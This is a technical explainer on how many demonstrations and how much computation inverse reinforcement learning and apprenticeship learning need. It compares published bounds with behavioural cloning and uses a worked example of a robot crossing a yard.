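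Komanduru and Honorio (2021) show in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. The learner again knows the policy and estimates the transitions from observed trajectories. The proof constructs a large family of problems with two actions. The expert's action always leads to each state with probability 1/n, while the other action has slightly different transition probabilities in each problem. Each problem has its own reward, under which the expert's action is optimal in that problem but in none of the others. To choose a correct reward from this collection, the learner must identify the problem. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often it can do so from a given amount of data.

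For 1,000 states, n² log(nk) is roughly a thousand times n log n, even before accounting for the constants and the shrinking α. Neither rate determines how many times an expert has to demonstrate a task.

### How computation grows

A learner with unlimited demonstrations may still be unable to process them. Arora and Doshi list the disproportionate growth of computation with problem size among the main challenges of IRL. One cause is that the learner must work out how often a policy visits each state. Each state's frequency depends on the frequencies of all the states that can lead to it, so a program has to keep updating them together until they stop changing. In general, each round of updates goes through every pair of states. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 1.1 trillion pairs, and a full table of transition probabilities for just one action would take 8.8 terabytes at eight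 bytes per entry.

Many tasks have structure that greatly reduces this. If each action either changes one specific variable or has no effect, every state has only two possible successors per action. The table then has about 2.1 million non-zero entries, which an ordinary laptop can handle, but with 40 variables it has 2.2 trillion.

The computation needed for Ng and Russell's inequalities also grows quickly with the number of states. The yard's 300 inequalities in 100 unknown rewards have 30,000 coefficients, and adding a neighbour who walks about raises that to 300 million. Calculating the coefficients involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column per state. With S states, standard methods take on the order of S³ operations, or a million for the original yard and a trillion with the moving neighbour.

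Choosing a policy that performs well under every feasible reward can be even harder. Lazzati and Metelli point out that minimising the worst-case loss is computationally hard in general, even when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Finding the worst case requires maximising a convex function, whose maximum may lie at any corner of the set of allowed rewards. In the yard, a reward function with a separate value for each square and action has 400 dimensions, and even a box in 400 dimensions has 2^400 corners.

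A learner cannot list the feasible set either, because it contains infinitely many rewards. CATY-IRL avoids this by testing one candidate reward at a time. It can collect one set of trials and reuse it for every candidate. This works well for a shortlist, but not for a search through every table. Even if each of the yard's 100 squares could only have a reward of +1 or −1, there would be about 10^30 tables to test.

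## How known features cut the number of demonstrations

In the tabular setting, the learner has to learn about each state separately. It needs much less information from the demonstrations if the reward is a weighted sum of k features it already knows and the robot only has to perform as well as the expert. In that case, it only has to estimate the expert's average for each of the k features. Abbeel and Ng calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate these averages well, and their result does not depend on the number of states.

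### Why matching the averages is enough

Under a linear reward, a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), because the same weights apply at every step and on every trajectory. The robot's total minus the expert's is therefore w · (μ(π) − μ_E), where μ_E is the expert's feature expectations. Suppose the robot's feature expectations are 0.05 higher than the expert's for grass, 0.03 lower for mud and equal for the neighbour. With the owner's weights of −0.1 for grass and −0.5 for mud, the difference is −0.005 + 0.015 = 0.01.

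The weights are unknown, so the limit on the difference between the robot's total and the expert's must hold for all of them. Abbeel and Ng assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. They apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a weighted sum is at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the vector of gaps. The weight vector's length is at most 1, so the totals differ by at most √(0.05² + 0.03²), or about 0.058. In general, if the robot's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its total will be within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights.

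*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this search for a matching policy as a practical reformulation of IRL. The argument does not require an optimal expert. A suboptimal expert also has feature expectations, and a robot that matches them will perform about as badly as the expert.

### How many recordings give accurate averages

Abbeel and Ng's proof starts with a single feature. Since the feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a chance of at most 2e^(−2τ²m) that the average of this rescaled total over m independent demonstrations differs from its expected value by more than τ.

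With k features, the chance that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate chances, or 2k·e^(−2τ²m). This step, called a union bound, doesn't require the features to be independent, so the same recordings can be used for all of them.

The remaining step is to choose τ. If every average is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the whole vector is within a distance of ε/2. The other half of ε is left for the robot's failure to match the averages exactly. On the rescaled axis this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting the chance of failure to δ and solving for m gives

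m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The bound does not depend on the number of states because the learner first reduces each recording to k numbers. A state that the expert seldom visits contributes little to those numbers, so knowing little about it causes little error. If the neighbour starts walking about the yard, the number of states rises from 100 to 10,000, but the bound does not change because there are still three features.

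The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the tolerance as a share of 1/(1 − γ), the largest total reward a policy can earn. With 64 features, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of one tenth of that maximum, the condition requires about 100,000 demonstrations.

### Turning the averages into a policy

A list of averages does not tell the robot how to move. Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms that find a suitable policy, and the simpler one is the projection method. It keeps a current point, which is the feature expectations of some mixture of policies, and moves that point towards the expert's in rounds:

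1. Subtract the current point from the expert's feature expectations and use the difference as reward weights. Features that the robot collects too little of get a positive weight, and those it collects too much of get a negative one.
2. Solve the decision process for those weights, and compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy.
3. Draw a line from the current point to the new policy's point, and move to the place on the line closest to the expert's.
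4. Stop if the remaining distance is small enough. Otherwise start another round.

Suppose the owner walks around the mud on three crossings out of four, which gives 6.73 for grass and 0.28 for mud. The robot starts with a policy of always going straight across, and the distance between this policy and the owner's is 1.58. The neighbour's weight stays at zero because every policy here passes the neighbour once.

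| Round | Weight on grass | Weight on mud | Best policy for these weights | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | −0.84 | Stay on the grass forever | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.49 | Walk around the mud | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.12 | Go straight across | 0.22 |

In round 1, the straight path has too little grass, so the method rewards grass and produces a robot that never leaves it. In round 2, mud is four times as bad as grass, and in round 3, it is less than half as bad. Each round's weights only push the mixture in the direction it still has to go, and are not estimates of what the owner cares about.

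After the last round, a quadratic program finds the mixture of the collected policies that lies closest to the expert. In the yard, the robot can take the detour with probability 3/4 and the straight path with probability 1/4, which matches the owner exactly. It chooses at the gate and keeps to that path for the whole crossing. With k features, a mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could look through the policies and pick one, since at least one of them performs within ε of the expert under the true weights.

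Their other algorithm, the max-margin method, considers all the earlier policies when choosing the next weights. It would have stopped after round 2 here, because the straight path and the detour together are enough. However, it has to solve a quadratic program in every round.

Both methods are guaranteed to finish. Each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor, and the number of rounds is at most of order k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(k/(ε(1 − γ))). For 64 features and a tolerance of one tenth, each round reduces the distance to at most 0.99992 of its previous value, and the limit is about 56,000 rounds. Extra rounds take more computation but no more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng ran only 30 rounds in their driving experiments.

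### Why the number of features can stay inside the logarithm

The factor k in front of the logarithm is the expensive part of Abbeel and Ng's condition. With 6,400 features it brings the count to about 16 million. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound without it:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Their gain comes from how they measure the gap between robot and expert. In the example with gaps of 0.05 and 0.03, Cauchy–Schwarz gave a limit of 0.058. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the limit is only 0.05, reached when all the weight is on the larger gap. The two limits differ more with more features. If 64 averages are each off by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.08, but the difference in total reward is still at most 0.01.

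So the demonstrations only have to make the largest error small, and each average may be off by about ε instead of ε/√k. The number of demonstrations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, so allowing an error √k times larger reduces that number by a factor of k. The number still depends on k through the factor ln(2k/δ), which comes from the union bound.

The value of ε′ is smaller than ε because the total tolerance ε has to cover several errors. If the learner plans exactly, the recordings are long, and the features can represent the reward exactly, Syed and Schapire's formula gives ε′ = ε/3. The table uses this value, with ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

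| Features | Sufficient demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Sufficient demonstrations, Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2,900 | about 8,600 |
| 64 | about 100,000 | about 14,000 |
| 6,400 | about 16 million | about 22,000 |

Dividing the tolerance by three multiplies the sufficient number of demonstrations by nine, so the newer bound is lower only when there are more than nine features. Above that, a designer who is unsure whether a feature matters can include it and add almost no demonstrations. Increasing the number of features from 64 to 6,400 raises the sufficient number by less than 60 per cent.

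The difference between the bounds probably comes from the proofs rather than the algorithms. Syed and Schapire believe the lower count also applies to Abbeel and Ng's projection method, and they cite a conversation with Abbeel. The argument is short when some mixture of policies can reproduce the estimated averages. Cauchy–Schwarz accounts for the small distance between the robot's averages and the estimates, and the limit on the largest error accounts for the distance between the estimates and the expert's averages. The factor k disappears, which leaves about 1,600 demonstrations for 64 features. The argument is harder when noise makes the estimated averages impossible for any policy to produce, because the projection method can then only approach them, and it measures closeness by Euclidean distance.

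All of this depends on limiting the sum of the weights. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, let every weight be as large as 1. In the worst case, the reward puts full weight on every feature, so the gaps add up, and the number of demonstrations they show to be sufficient grows with the square of the number of features. Much of that growth comes from the scale of the reward. With k weights of size 1, the reward for a single step can be as large as k, so a fixed ε becomes stricter relative to the reward as features are added. If ε grows in proportion to k, the square cancels and only the logarithm remains.

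The same limit on the largest error in any coordinate is enough when the aim is a high average reward per step over an indefinite period. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the condition m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε², or 1,570 samples for 64 features and ε = 0.1. The condition has no discount factor, but each sample is one state drawn from the expert's long-run distribution of states. Neighbouring states in a recording are closely related, so they cannot simply be counted as separate samples.

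Cutting the recordings short also uses up some of the error tolerance, ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, stopping after 47 steps introduces an error of 0.1, according to the formula in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019). Syed and Schapire subtract twice that error from the tolerance before dividing by three, which raises the number of demonstrations needed for 64 features from about 14,000 to 22,000. With recordings of 70 steps, the number is below 15,000. Where an expert can easily continue for another 23 steps, doing so takes much less effort than finding thousands of extra demonstrations.

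### How far the bounds are from what a task needs

The proofs show that these numbers are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. For the yard, with three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's condition requires about 287,000 crossings. Suppose the learner knows that the owner uses only two paths. It then only has to estimate the share of crossings in which the owner takes the detour. An error of x in that share changes the grass total by 1.78x and the mud total by 1.12x, so the robot's total reward is off by at most 1.78x. Estimating the share to within 0.056 keeps this error below ε, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 588 crossings are enough to do so.

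The bound is so much higher because it allows for feature totals that vary between 0 and 10 from one demonstration to the next. The owner's grass total varies only between 5.39 and 7.18, and the total for the neighbour does not vary at all. The averages settle quickly when an expert behaves consistently. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories in a grid experiment with 64 features.

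A handful of demonstrations may not be enough, even when the bound is loose. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa tested learning from averages computed over very few demonstrations. They used square grids with 256 or 576 states, where a move succeeded with probability 0.9. The reward depended on the region of the grid, with one feature per region. They gave the learner ten demonstrations of 50 steps each and used the resulting averages in two established methods. Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin, and a linear programming method looks directly for a policy that does well on every feature.

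The table gives the average reward per step. In the bootstrapped version, Boularias and Chaib-Draa replaced the plain averages with an estimate that also uses the known transition probabilities.

| Grid and number of features | Expert | Margin method, plain averages | Margin method, bootstrapped | Linear programming, plain averages | Linear programming, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, 16 features | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
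| 16 × 16, 64 features | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 24 × 24, 144 features | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 24 × 24, 576 features | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With plain averages, both methods earned almost nothing, even with 16 features. Boularias and Chaib-Draa attribute this to the small number of demonstrations, but they also note that the expert's averages cover 50 steps, while the methods compare them with totals for policies that run forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first 50 steps contain only about 40 per cent of the discounted total for a feature that is always 1. More recordings of the same length would not correct this mismatch, so the small number of demonstrations cannot be the only cause of the near-zero scores.

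Their remedy is to fill in the parts of the expert's policy that are missing from the demonstrations. For the margin method, the learner assumes that the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state. It keeps the expert's actions in every state that occurs in the demonstrations. In all other states, it assumes the expert takes the best action under the current guess at the weights. The learner can then calculate the feature expectations of this complete policy exactly from the transition probabilities. With this change, ten demonstrations were enough to match the expert on the smaller grid with 16 or 64 features.

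The method fails in the last row, where each of the 576 states has its own feature. This is the tabular setting again, so the learner cannot apply what it saw in one state to another. The bootstrapped objective also requires computing two optimal policies per round instead of one, and it can have many local minima, up to one for each way of choosing actions in the states the expert never visited.

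Plain averages work less well when the situations are more varied. On a simulated racetrack where the car always started from the same place, the margin method did well with them because the demonstrations covered most of the states the car could reach. On a second track with random starting positions, the margin method with plain averages did not learn a good policy, while the bootstrapped version was close to optimal.

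### What knowing the sign of each feature can replace

A designer often knows whether a feature is good or bad without knowing how much it matters. For example, almost everyone would want a car to hit other cars less often, other things being equal. Syed and Schapire use this knowledge by defining each feature so that more of it is never worse, and requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

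They then treat learning as a game. The robot picks a mixture of policies, and an imagined opponent picks the weights that make the robot look worst compared with the expert. The robot's best choice solves

v* = max over policies of min over weights of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ].

The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the expert. If the robot can beat the expert on every feature at once, v* is positive and the robot outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method cannot guarantee this improvement, because a robot that matches the expert's feature expectations also copies the expert's failings.

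The game is far too large to write down because it has one column for every deterministic policy, and the yard alone has 4^100 of these. Syed and Schapire instead solve it with a multiplicative weights algorithm, which starts with equal weights on all features. Each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's. It then multiplies each weight by a factor slightly below 1, using a smaller factor where the policy did better, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Features on which the robot lags behind the expert therefore gain weight. At the end, the robot chooses at random among the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method.

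The multiplicative weights algorithm was compared with the projection method in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove at top speed and ignored the traffic, with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while the multiplicative weights algorithm kept the speed and reduced the collisions to 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this too, while the multiplicative weights algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

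The same algorithm can run without an expert if μ_E is set to zero. It then looks for the policy with the highest total reward under the worst possible weights. In the simulator, this policy drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, as did the policy learned from the bad expert. Both results came entirely from the signs of the three features.

The yard shows why this does not always work. All three features lower the reward, and the worst-case weights fall on whichever has the largest total. That is grass on both paths, at 7.18 for the detour and 5.39 for the straight path, so the algorithm rejects the detour. It can lower the grass total further by postponing the rest of the journey. If the robot walks back and forth between the two muddy squares for ten extra steps, its grass total falls to 4.55 and its mud total rises to 4.24, so the larger of the two is lower than before.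 The owner values this crossing at −2.97, about twice as bad as going straight across. Avoiding mud in the yard means crossing more grass, and the signs alone do not determine which matters more. The features hardly conflicted in the simulator, where one way of driving was acceptable on all of them.

One demonstration can be enough for the robot to choose the detour if the owner always takes it. The robot's penalties are then measured relative to the owner's. Any path through the mud does worse than the owner's path on the mud feature, so its worst case is worse than copying the detour.

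The designer must also get the signs right. If the owner actually enjoyed mud, the robot would treat every visit to it as a mistake to improve on. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the robot goes back to imitating the expert. With 64 features, it also raises the number of demonstrations the formula gives by about 9 per cent. In practice no extra demonstrations are needed, because the average for a feature also gives the average for its negative.

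### The learner's own trials still depend on the states

All the counts so far assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities or can learn them without the expert. Abbeel and Ng state that they do not use the demonstrations to learn them. If the demonstrations must also supply the transitions, much of the reduction in demonstrations disappears. Syed and Schapire sketch a method in which the learner estimates the transitions for actions the expert often takes and assumes that every other action leads to a dead end. The sufficient number of expert trajectories then includes a term of order S³A/ε³, ignoring logarithms. In the yard, with 100 squares and four actions, S³A/ε³ is 4 billion at ε = 0.1.

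CATY-IRL, the algorithm for testing candidate rewards against an expert, explicitly separates demonstrations from trials. Lazzati and colleagues analyse it under three sets of assumptions. The table gives the number of trials needed to cover every allowed reward when there are many states or features, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| What is linear in d known features | Sufficient demonstrations | Sufficient trials by the learner |
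|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tabular) | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| The reward only | H³d/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| The reward and the transitions (linear MDP) | H³d/ε² | H⁵d²/ε² |

With linear rewards, the algorithm averages the expert's features at each step and multiplies the averages by the weights of each candidate reward it tests. For the yard, this replaces 400 with 3 in the demonstration bound. Syed and Schapire's bound grows only with the logarithm of d, but this one grows with d itself because a limit on the Euclidean length of the weights allows many small errors to add up. The task is also more demanding than matching the expert's performance, since the estimate has to be accurate for every allowed reward.

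Assuming a linear reward does not change the number of trials the learner needs. To score a candidate reward, the learner must also know the highest total any policy could earn under it, which depends on where each action leads. Knowing that two squares are both grass gives no information about what lies next to them. If the neighbour starts walking about, the number of states rises a hundredfold and the bound on trials rises by a factor of 10,000, while the demonstration bound for linear rewards stays the same.

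Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of trials must grow in proportion to SA even for a single candidate reward, so a better algorithm could not remove this dependence. Restricting rewards to linear ones does not remove it either, because any single reward is linear in one feature, namely itself.

In a linear MDP, the number of trials does not depend on the number of states, because the features also determine the transitions. Two state-action pairs with the same features must have the same probabilities for every next state, which is a severe condition. The yard's three features violate it, because moving east from two different grass squares leads to different places. If every move succeeds, the 100 squares are 100 distinct destinations, and a linear model needs at least 100 features to represent them. The demonstration bound would then also use that larger d.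 Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are too strong for many real applications, and they have not tested the algorithm empirically.

Sometimes the learner cannot run trials, because a mistake could wreck a helicopter or injure someone. In a 2025 extension, Lazzati and colleagues let it use a fixed set of old recordings instead. Their bound for the tabular setting includes a factor of 1/d_min, where d_min reflects how well the recordings cover the environment. If the least-covered situation that matters appears in one recording out of a thousand, that factor is about 1,000. They give no corresponding result for linear MDPs.

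## Whether learning a reward takes fewer demonstrations than copying the expert

A robot that only has to cross the owner's yard doesn't need a reward. It could instead use the recordings to train a classifier that predicts which move the owner makes on each square, a method called behavioural cloning. This needs no transition probabilities, trials or planning, so it avoids most of the computation that IRL requires. As long as the yard stays the same, the main reason to learn a reward is that it might take fewer demonstrations.

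### A grid where copying did worse

Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, or 16,384 states, divided into 64 equal regions. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its attempts produced a random move instead. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of having a positive reward, so a typical grid had about six rewarding regions. The IRL learner had one feature per region. The expert followed an optimal policy from random starting squares.

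They tested three ways of copying. The first repeated the expert's action on any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two pooled the expert's actions within each region. One chose actions with the frequencies observed in the region, and the other always took the most common action.

Averaged over 20 grids, IRL came close to the expert's total reward with only a few trajectories, while the learners that copied the expert needed far more. IRL needed even fewer trajectories when it was also given the regions that carried a reward, but not the size of the reward.

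The square-by-square copier was slow because it could not apply what it learned on one square to any other, and a recording of 100 steps covers at most 0.6 per cent of the grid. The two regional copiers did better at first because the 256 squares in each region shared data, but they never matched the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng attribute this to the copiers' policies being too simple. To stay in a rewarding region, for example, the expert has to turn back with a different move at each edge, so a copier with a single move per region walks straight out.

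The IRL learner also had only 64 numbers to find. It could use them to compute a move for each of the 16,384 squares because it had the exact transition probabilities and could plan with them. The copying methods did not use the transition probabilities, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of planning. The experiment also favoured IRL because the true rewards were weighted sums of exactly the features the learner had.

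### How copying errors add up

A cloned policy that is nearly always right can still do badly, because a wrong move changes the situations that follow. After one wrong step in the yard, the robot may be on a square the owner never visited, where its classifier has no training data. Syed and Schapire bound the resulting loss of reward in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. Suppose an episode has H steps, and at each step the classifier mispredicts the expert's move in at most a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. If the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, the chance of any wrong move in an episode is at most εH. An episode with a wrong move loses at most H·R_max, where R_max is the highest reward for one step, so the expected loss is at most εH²R_max.

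For an expert whose moves vary, the general bound on the loss is 2√ε·H²R_max, where ε is the misprediction rate, H is the number of steps and R_max is the largest reward per step. If the expert is optimal, a bound of 4εH³R_max also holds. With 20 steps, rewards of at most 1 and one misprediction in 10,000, the general bound allows a loss of 8 out of a possible 20, and the bound for an optimal expert allows 3.2.

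An optimal expert is easier to copy because it chooses at random only between equally good moves. If a classifier always predicts the same one of two such moves, it will be wrong half the time, but the robot loses nothing. To halve the general bound on the robot's loss, the classifier's error rate has to fall to a quarter of its value, but for an optimal expert it only has to fall to half. Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts need to provide far fewer demonstrations.

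These bounds require the cloner to have a class of policies that a classifier can learn and that includes a close match to the expert. They do not assume a linear reward or any reward features.

In the tabular setting, the loss can be written directly in terms of the number of demonstrations, N. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) cites a bound by Rajaraman and colleagues of order

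min{H, SH²/N},

for S states and rewards of at most 1. The argument is short for an expert who always makes the same move in a given state at a given step. A state that occurs with probability p at some step contributes to the error only if all N demonstrations miss it. The chance that the expert is in such a state is at most p(1 − p)^N, which is always below 1/N. Adding this up over S states and H steps gives a chance of at most SH/N that the cloner ever reaches a situation it has not seen, and the mistake then costs at most H.

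For Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 100 steps and a tolerated loss of one tenth of the maximum, SH²/N gives about 16 million demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) proves that cloning is optimal in the worst case when the expert is deterministic and the learner has no access to the environment. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better, and the paper gives the first method whose loss provably grows more slowly than H². However, the paper puts the possible improvement at no more than a factor of H. Even the full factor would leave about 160,000 demonstrations for this grid, so planning with known transitions probably does not explain Abbeel and Ng's result without help from the features.

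### Where the horizon comes from

Because of the factor H², copying seems impractical for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examined this dependence for cloning by maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. According to the summary in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), the squared Hellinger distance between the learner and the expert falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. This distance measures how much their probability distributions over whole trajectories differ. The result requires a policy class that contains the expert's policy and is not too large.

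A simple case shows when the horizon matters. Suppose the learner has a list of M policies without any randomness, one of which is the expert's, and picks any policy that agrees with every recorded move. A policy that would depart from the expert in more than a share ε of episodes survives n demonstrations with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. By the union bound,

n ≥ ln(M/δ)/ε

demonstrations are enough to rule out all such policies with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula does not contain H.

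The horizon can still affect the number of demonstrations through M. If the robot chooses one move for each of the yard's 100 squares, M is 4^100, and about 1,400 demonstrations are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If it can choose a different move for each square at each of 20 steps, M is 4^2000, and about 28,000 are enough. The horizon can also affect how much reward the robot loses in a wrong episode. But if the only reward is 1 for reaching the gate, the robot loses at most 1, however long the episode is.

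### The maximum-entropy model of the expert

Cloning by maximum likelihood has a close counterpart in IRL, but it requires a model that gives every action some probability. The maximum-entropy model does this, because its expert is the entropy-regularised one from the identifiability theorems, with λ set to 1. As Gleave and Toyer derive it, the model starts from all policies whose feature expectations match the expert's, and selects the one that randomises most over its own actions. The resulting policy can be computed backwards from the last step:

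Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a,

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state at the next step. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm gives a slightly higher number because it includes the bonus for randomising.

The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions and its transitions. The transition probabilities don't depend on the reward, so only the actions help to estimate the reward. An occasional mistake by the expert makes a reward less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the likelihood with respect to each weight is proportional to the expert's total for that feature minus the model's. The likelihood is highest when the two totals match for every feature, which is also Abbeel and Ng's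 condition.

Suppose the yard's owner considers only the straight path and the detour, and does not discount. The grass weight is known to be −0.1, but the mud weight is unknown. As calculated earlier, a mud weight of −0.5 makes the detour about 1.8 times as likely as the straight path, so the model predicts an average of 0.71 muddy squares per crossing. If the owner takes the detour on three crossings out of four, the recorded average is 0.5, so the mud weight should be more negative. The likelihood is highest at −0.75, where the detour has a probability of 3/4 and the predicted average matches the recorded one.

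Gleave and Toyer warn that matching the expert's averages and maximising the likelihood are exactly equivalent only if the transitions in the recordings occur with their true frequencies. If the owner's wheelbarrow slides into the mud unusually often during the recordings, matching the averages treats some of that bad luck as the owner's choice, whereas the likelihood depends only on what the owner tried to do.

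### How fast the errors fall

Earlier bounds on the excess loss of IRL with n demonstrations shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for linear rewards and the maximum-entropy model, two measures of error fall in proportion to 1/n. One is the squared error in the weights, scaled by how strongly each weight affects behaviour. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the expert's trajectories are under the expert's policy than under the learner's. If no reward in the class fits the expert exactly, the guarantee covers only the amount by which the divergence exceeds the lowest achievable value.

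The table applies the standard large-sample formulas to the owner who takes the detour on three crossings out of four, with the mud weight as the only unknown.

| Crossings recorded | Typical error in the share of detours | Typical error in the mud weight | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.12 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.0013 |
| 1,600 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

Four times as many crossings reduce the divergence to a quarter but only halve the error in the weight. The error in the robot's average reward also halves, because that reward depends directly on the robot's share of detours. The divergence's faster rate is consistent with the earlier bounds that grow with 1/ε², because the divergence scales with the square of the error.

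The theorem assumes independent demonstrations of fixed length, bounded features, a known level of randomness in the expert's choices, a learner that can plan in the environment, and enough demonstrations for the large-sample result to hold. Every change in the weights must also affect behaviour. The example meets this condition by fixing the weight on grass, because the choice between the two paths reveals only one combination of the grass and mud weights. The expert does not have to visit every state.

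Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the error in the weights when the environment has no randomness and the expert fits the model exactly. Even a learner that already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood cannot reliably achieve a squared error below the order of d/n, where d is the number of features. They give no matching lower bound for the divergence and have not tested the theory in experiments.

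In their comparison, IRL has no general advantage over cloning. In a deterministic environment, their form of IRL is identical to maximum-likelihood cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. With random transitions, the two methods agree given unlimited data but can give different answers with finite data. The restricted cloning may then use the data more efficiently, but its objective can have several local optima, so the best weights may be hard to compute.

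Foster, Block and Misra obtain the same d/n rate for cloning when the log action probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising term. IRL and cloning can therefore need about the same number of demonstrations when they have the same number of features and can both represent the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prefer IRL when a few reward features explain the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when the policy has a short description but no reward in the class leads to it.

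### Cloning first and finding a reward afterwards

A learner can also clone the expert first and work out a reward from the clone. For the maximum-entropy model, this only requires setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, which gives the reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s). If the owner turns off the straight path with probability 3/4 and continues with probability 1/4, turning off gets a reward of −0.29 and continuing gets −1.39. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, if the clone is exact, this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. In a different environment it can mislead, as any shaped reward can.

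The paper then adds a condition that selects one reward, such as a known reward for doing nothing in each state. With that condition, the learner can calculate the reward by estimating the long-run value of actions, which is a standard regression problem. The learner still needs enough demonstrations to estimate the policy.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much data this takes when there is no short list of features. They also clone first, and then select the compatible reward with the smallest average square. Their data are N steps of one long recording, so N does not count separate demonstrations. They assume that the long-run value of each action varies smoothly across a state space of d dimensions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the squared error in the reward falls in proportion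 to

N^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where a larger β means smoother values. With β = 1 and two dimensions, halving the squared error takes four times as many steps. With ten dimensions, it takes 64 times as many. They prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so in the worst case no other method can avoid this growth under the same assumptions. With a fixed number of features, the squared error halves whenever the amount of data doubles.

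### When the reward is simpler than the policy

These results suggest that learning a reward saves demonstrations only if the reward is simpler than the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Developers can use such data to adjust the policy directly, or they can fit a reward first and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning. The second method often works better in practice, even though a reward fitted to the data cannot contain more information than the data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce the same policy if the possible rewards correspond exactly to the possible policies.

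Their proposed explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. If so, the data are enough to learn a good judge, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for a simple reward. They report more support for this explanation than for the others they examined, but don't claim to have ruled those out. Their evidence comes from preference data, so it does not directly show how many demonstrations IRL needs.

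We can check the argument on Abbeel and Ng's grid with the earlier formula, n ≥ ln(M/δ)/ε, using ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For the table, we assume that each reward weight takes one of ten values and that a fixed rule breaks ties between equally good moves.

| Policies the learner considers | Number of candidates, M | Sufficient demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Any choice of one move per square | 4^16,384 | about 227,000 |
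| One move per region | 4^64 | about 920 if the list contained the expert's policy, but it does not |
| Optimal for some choice of 64 region weights | at most 10^64 | about 1,500 |
| Optimal for some weights on six known regions | at most 10^6 | about 170 |

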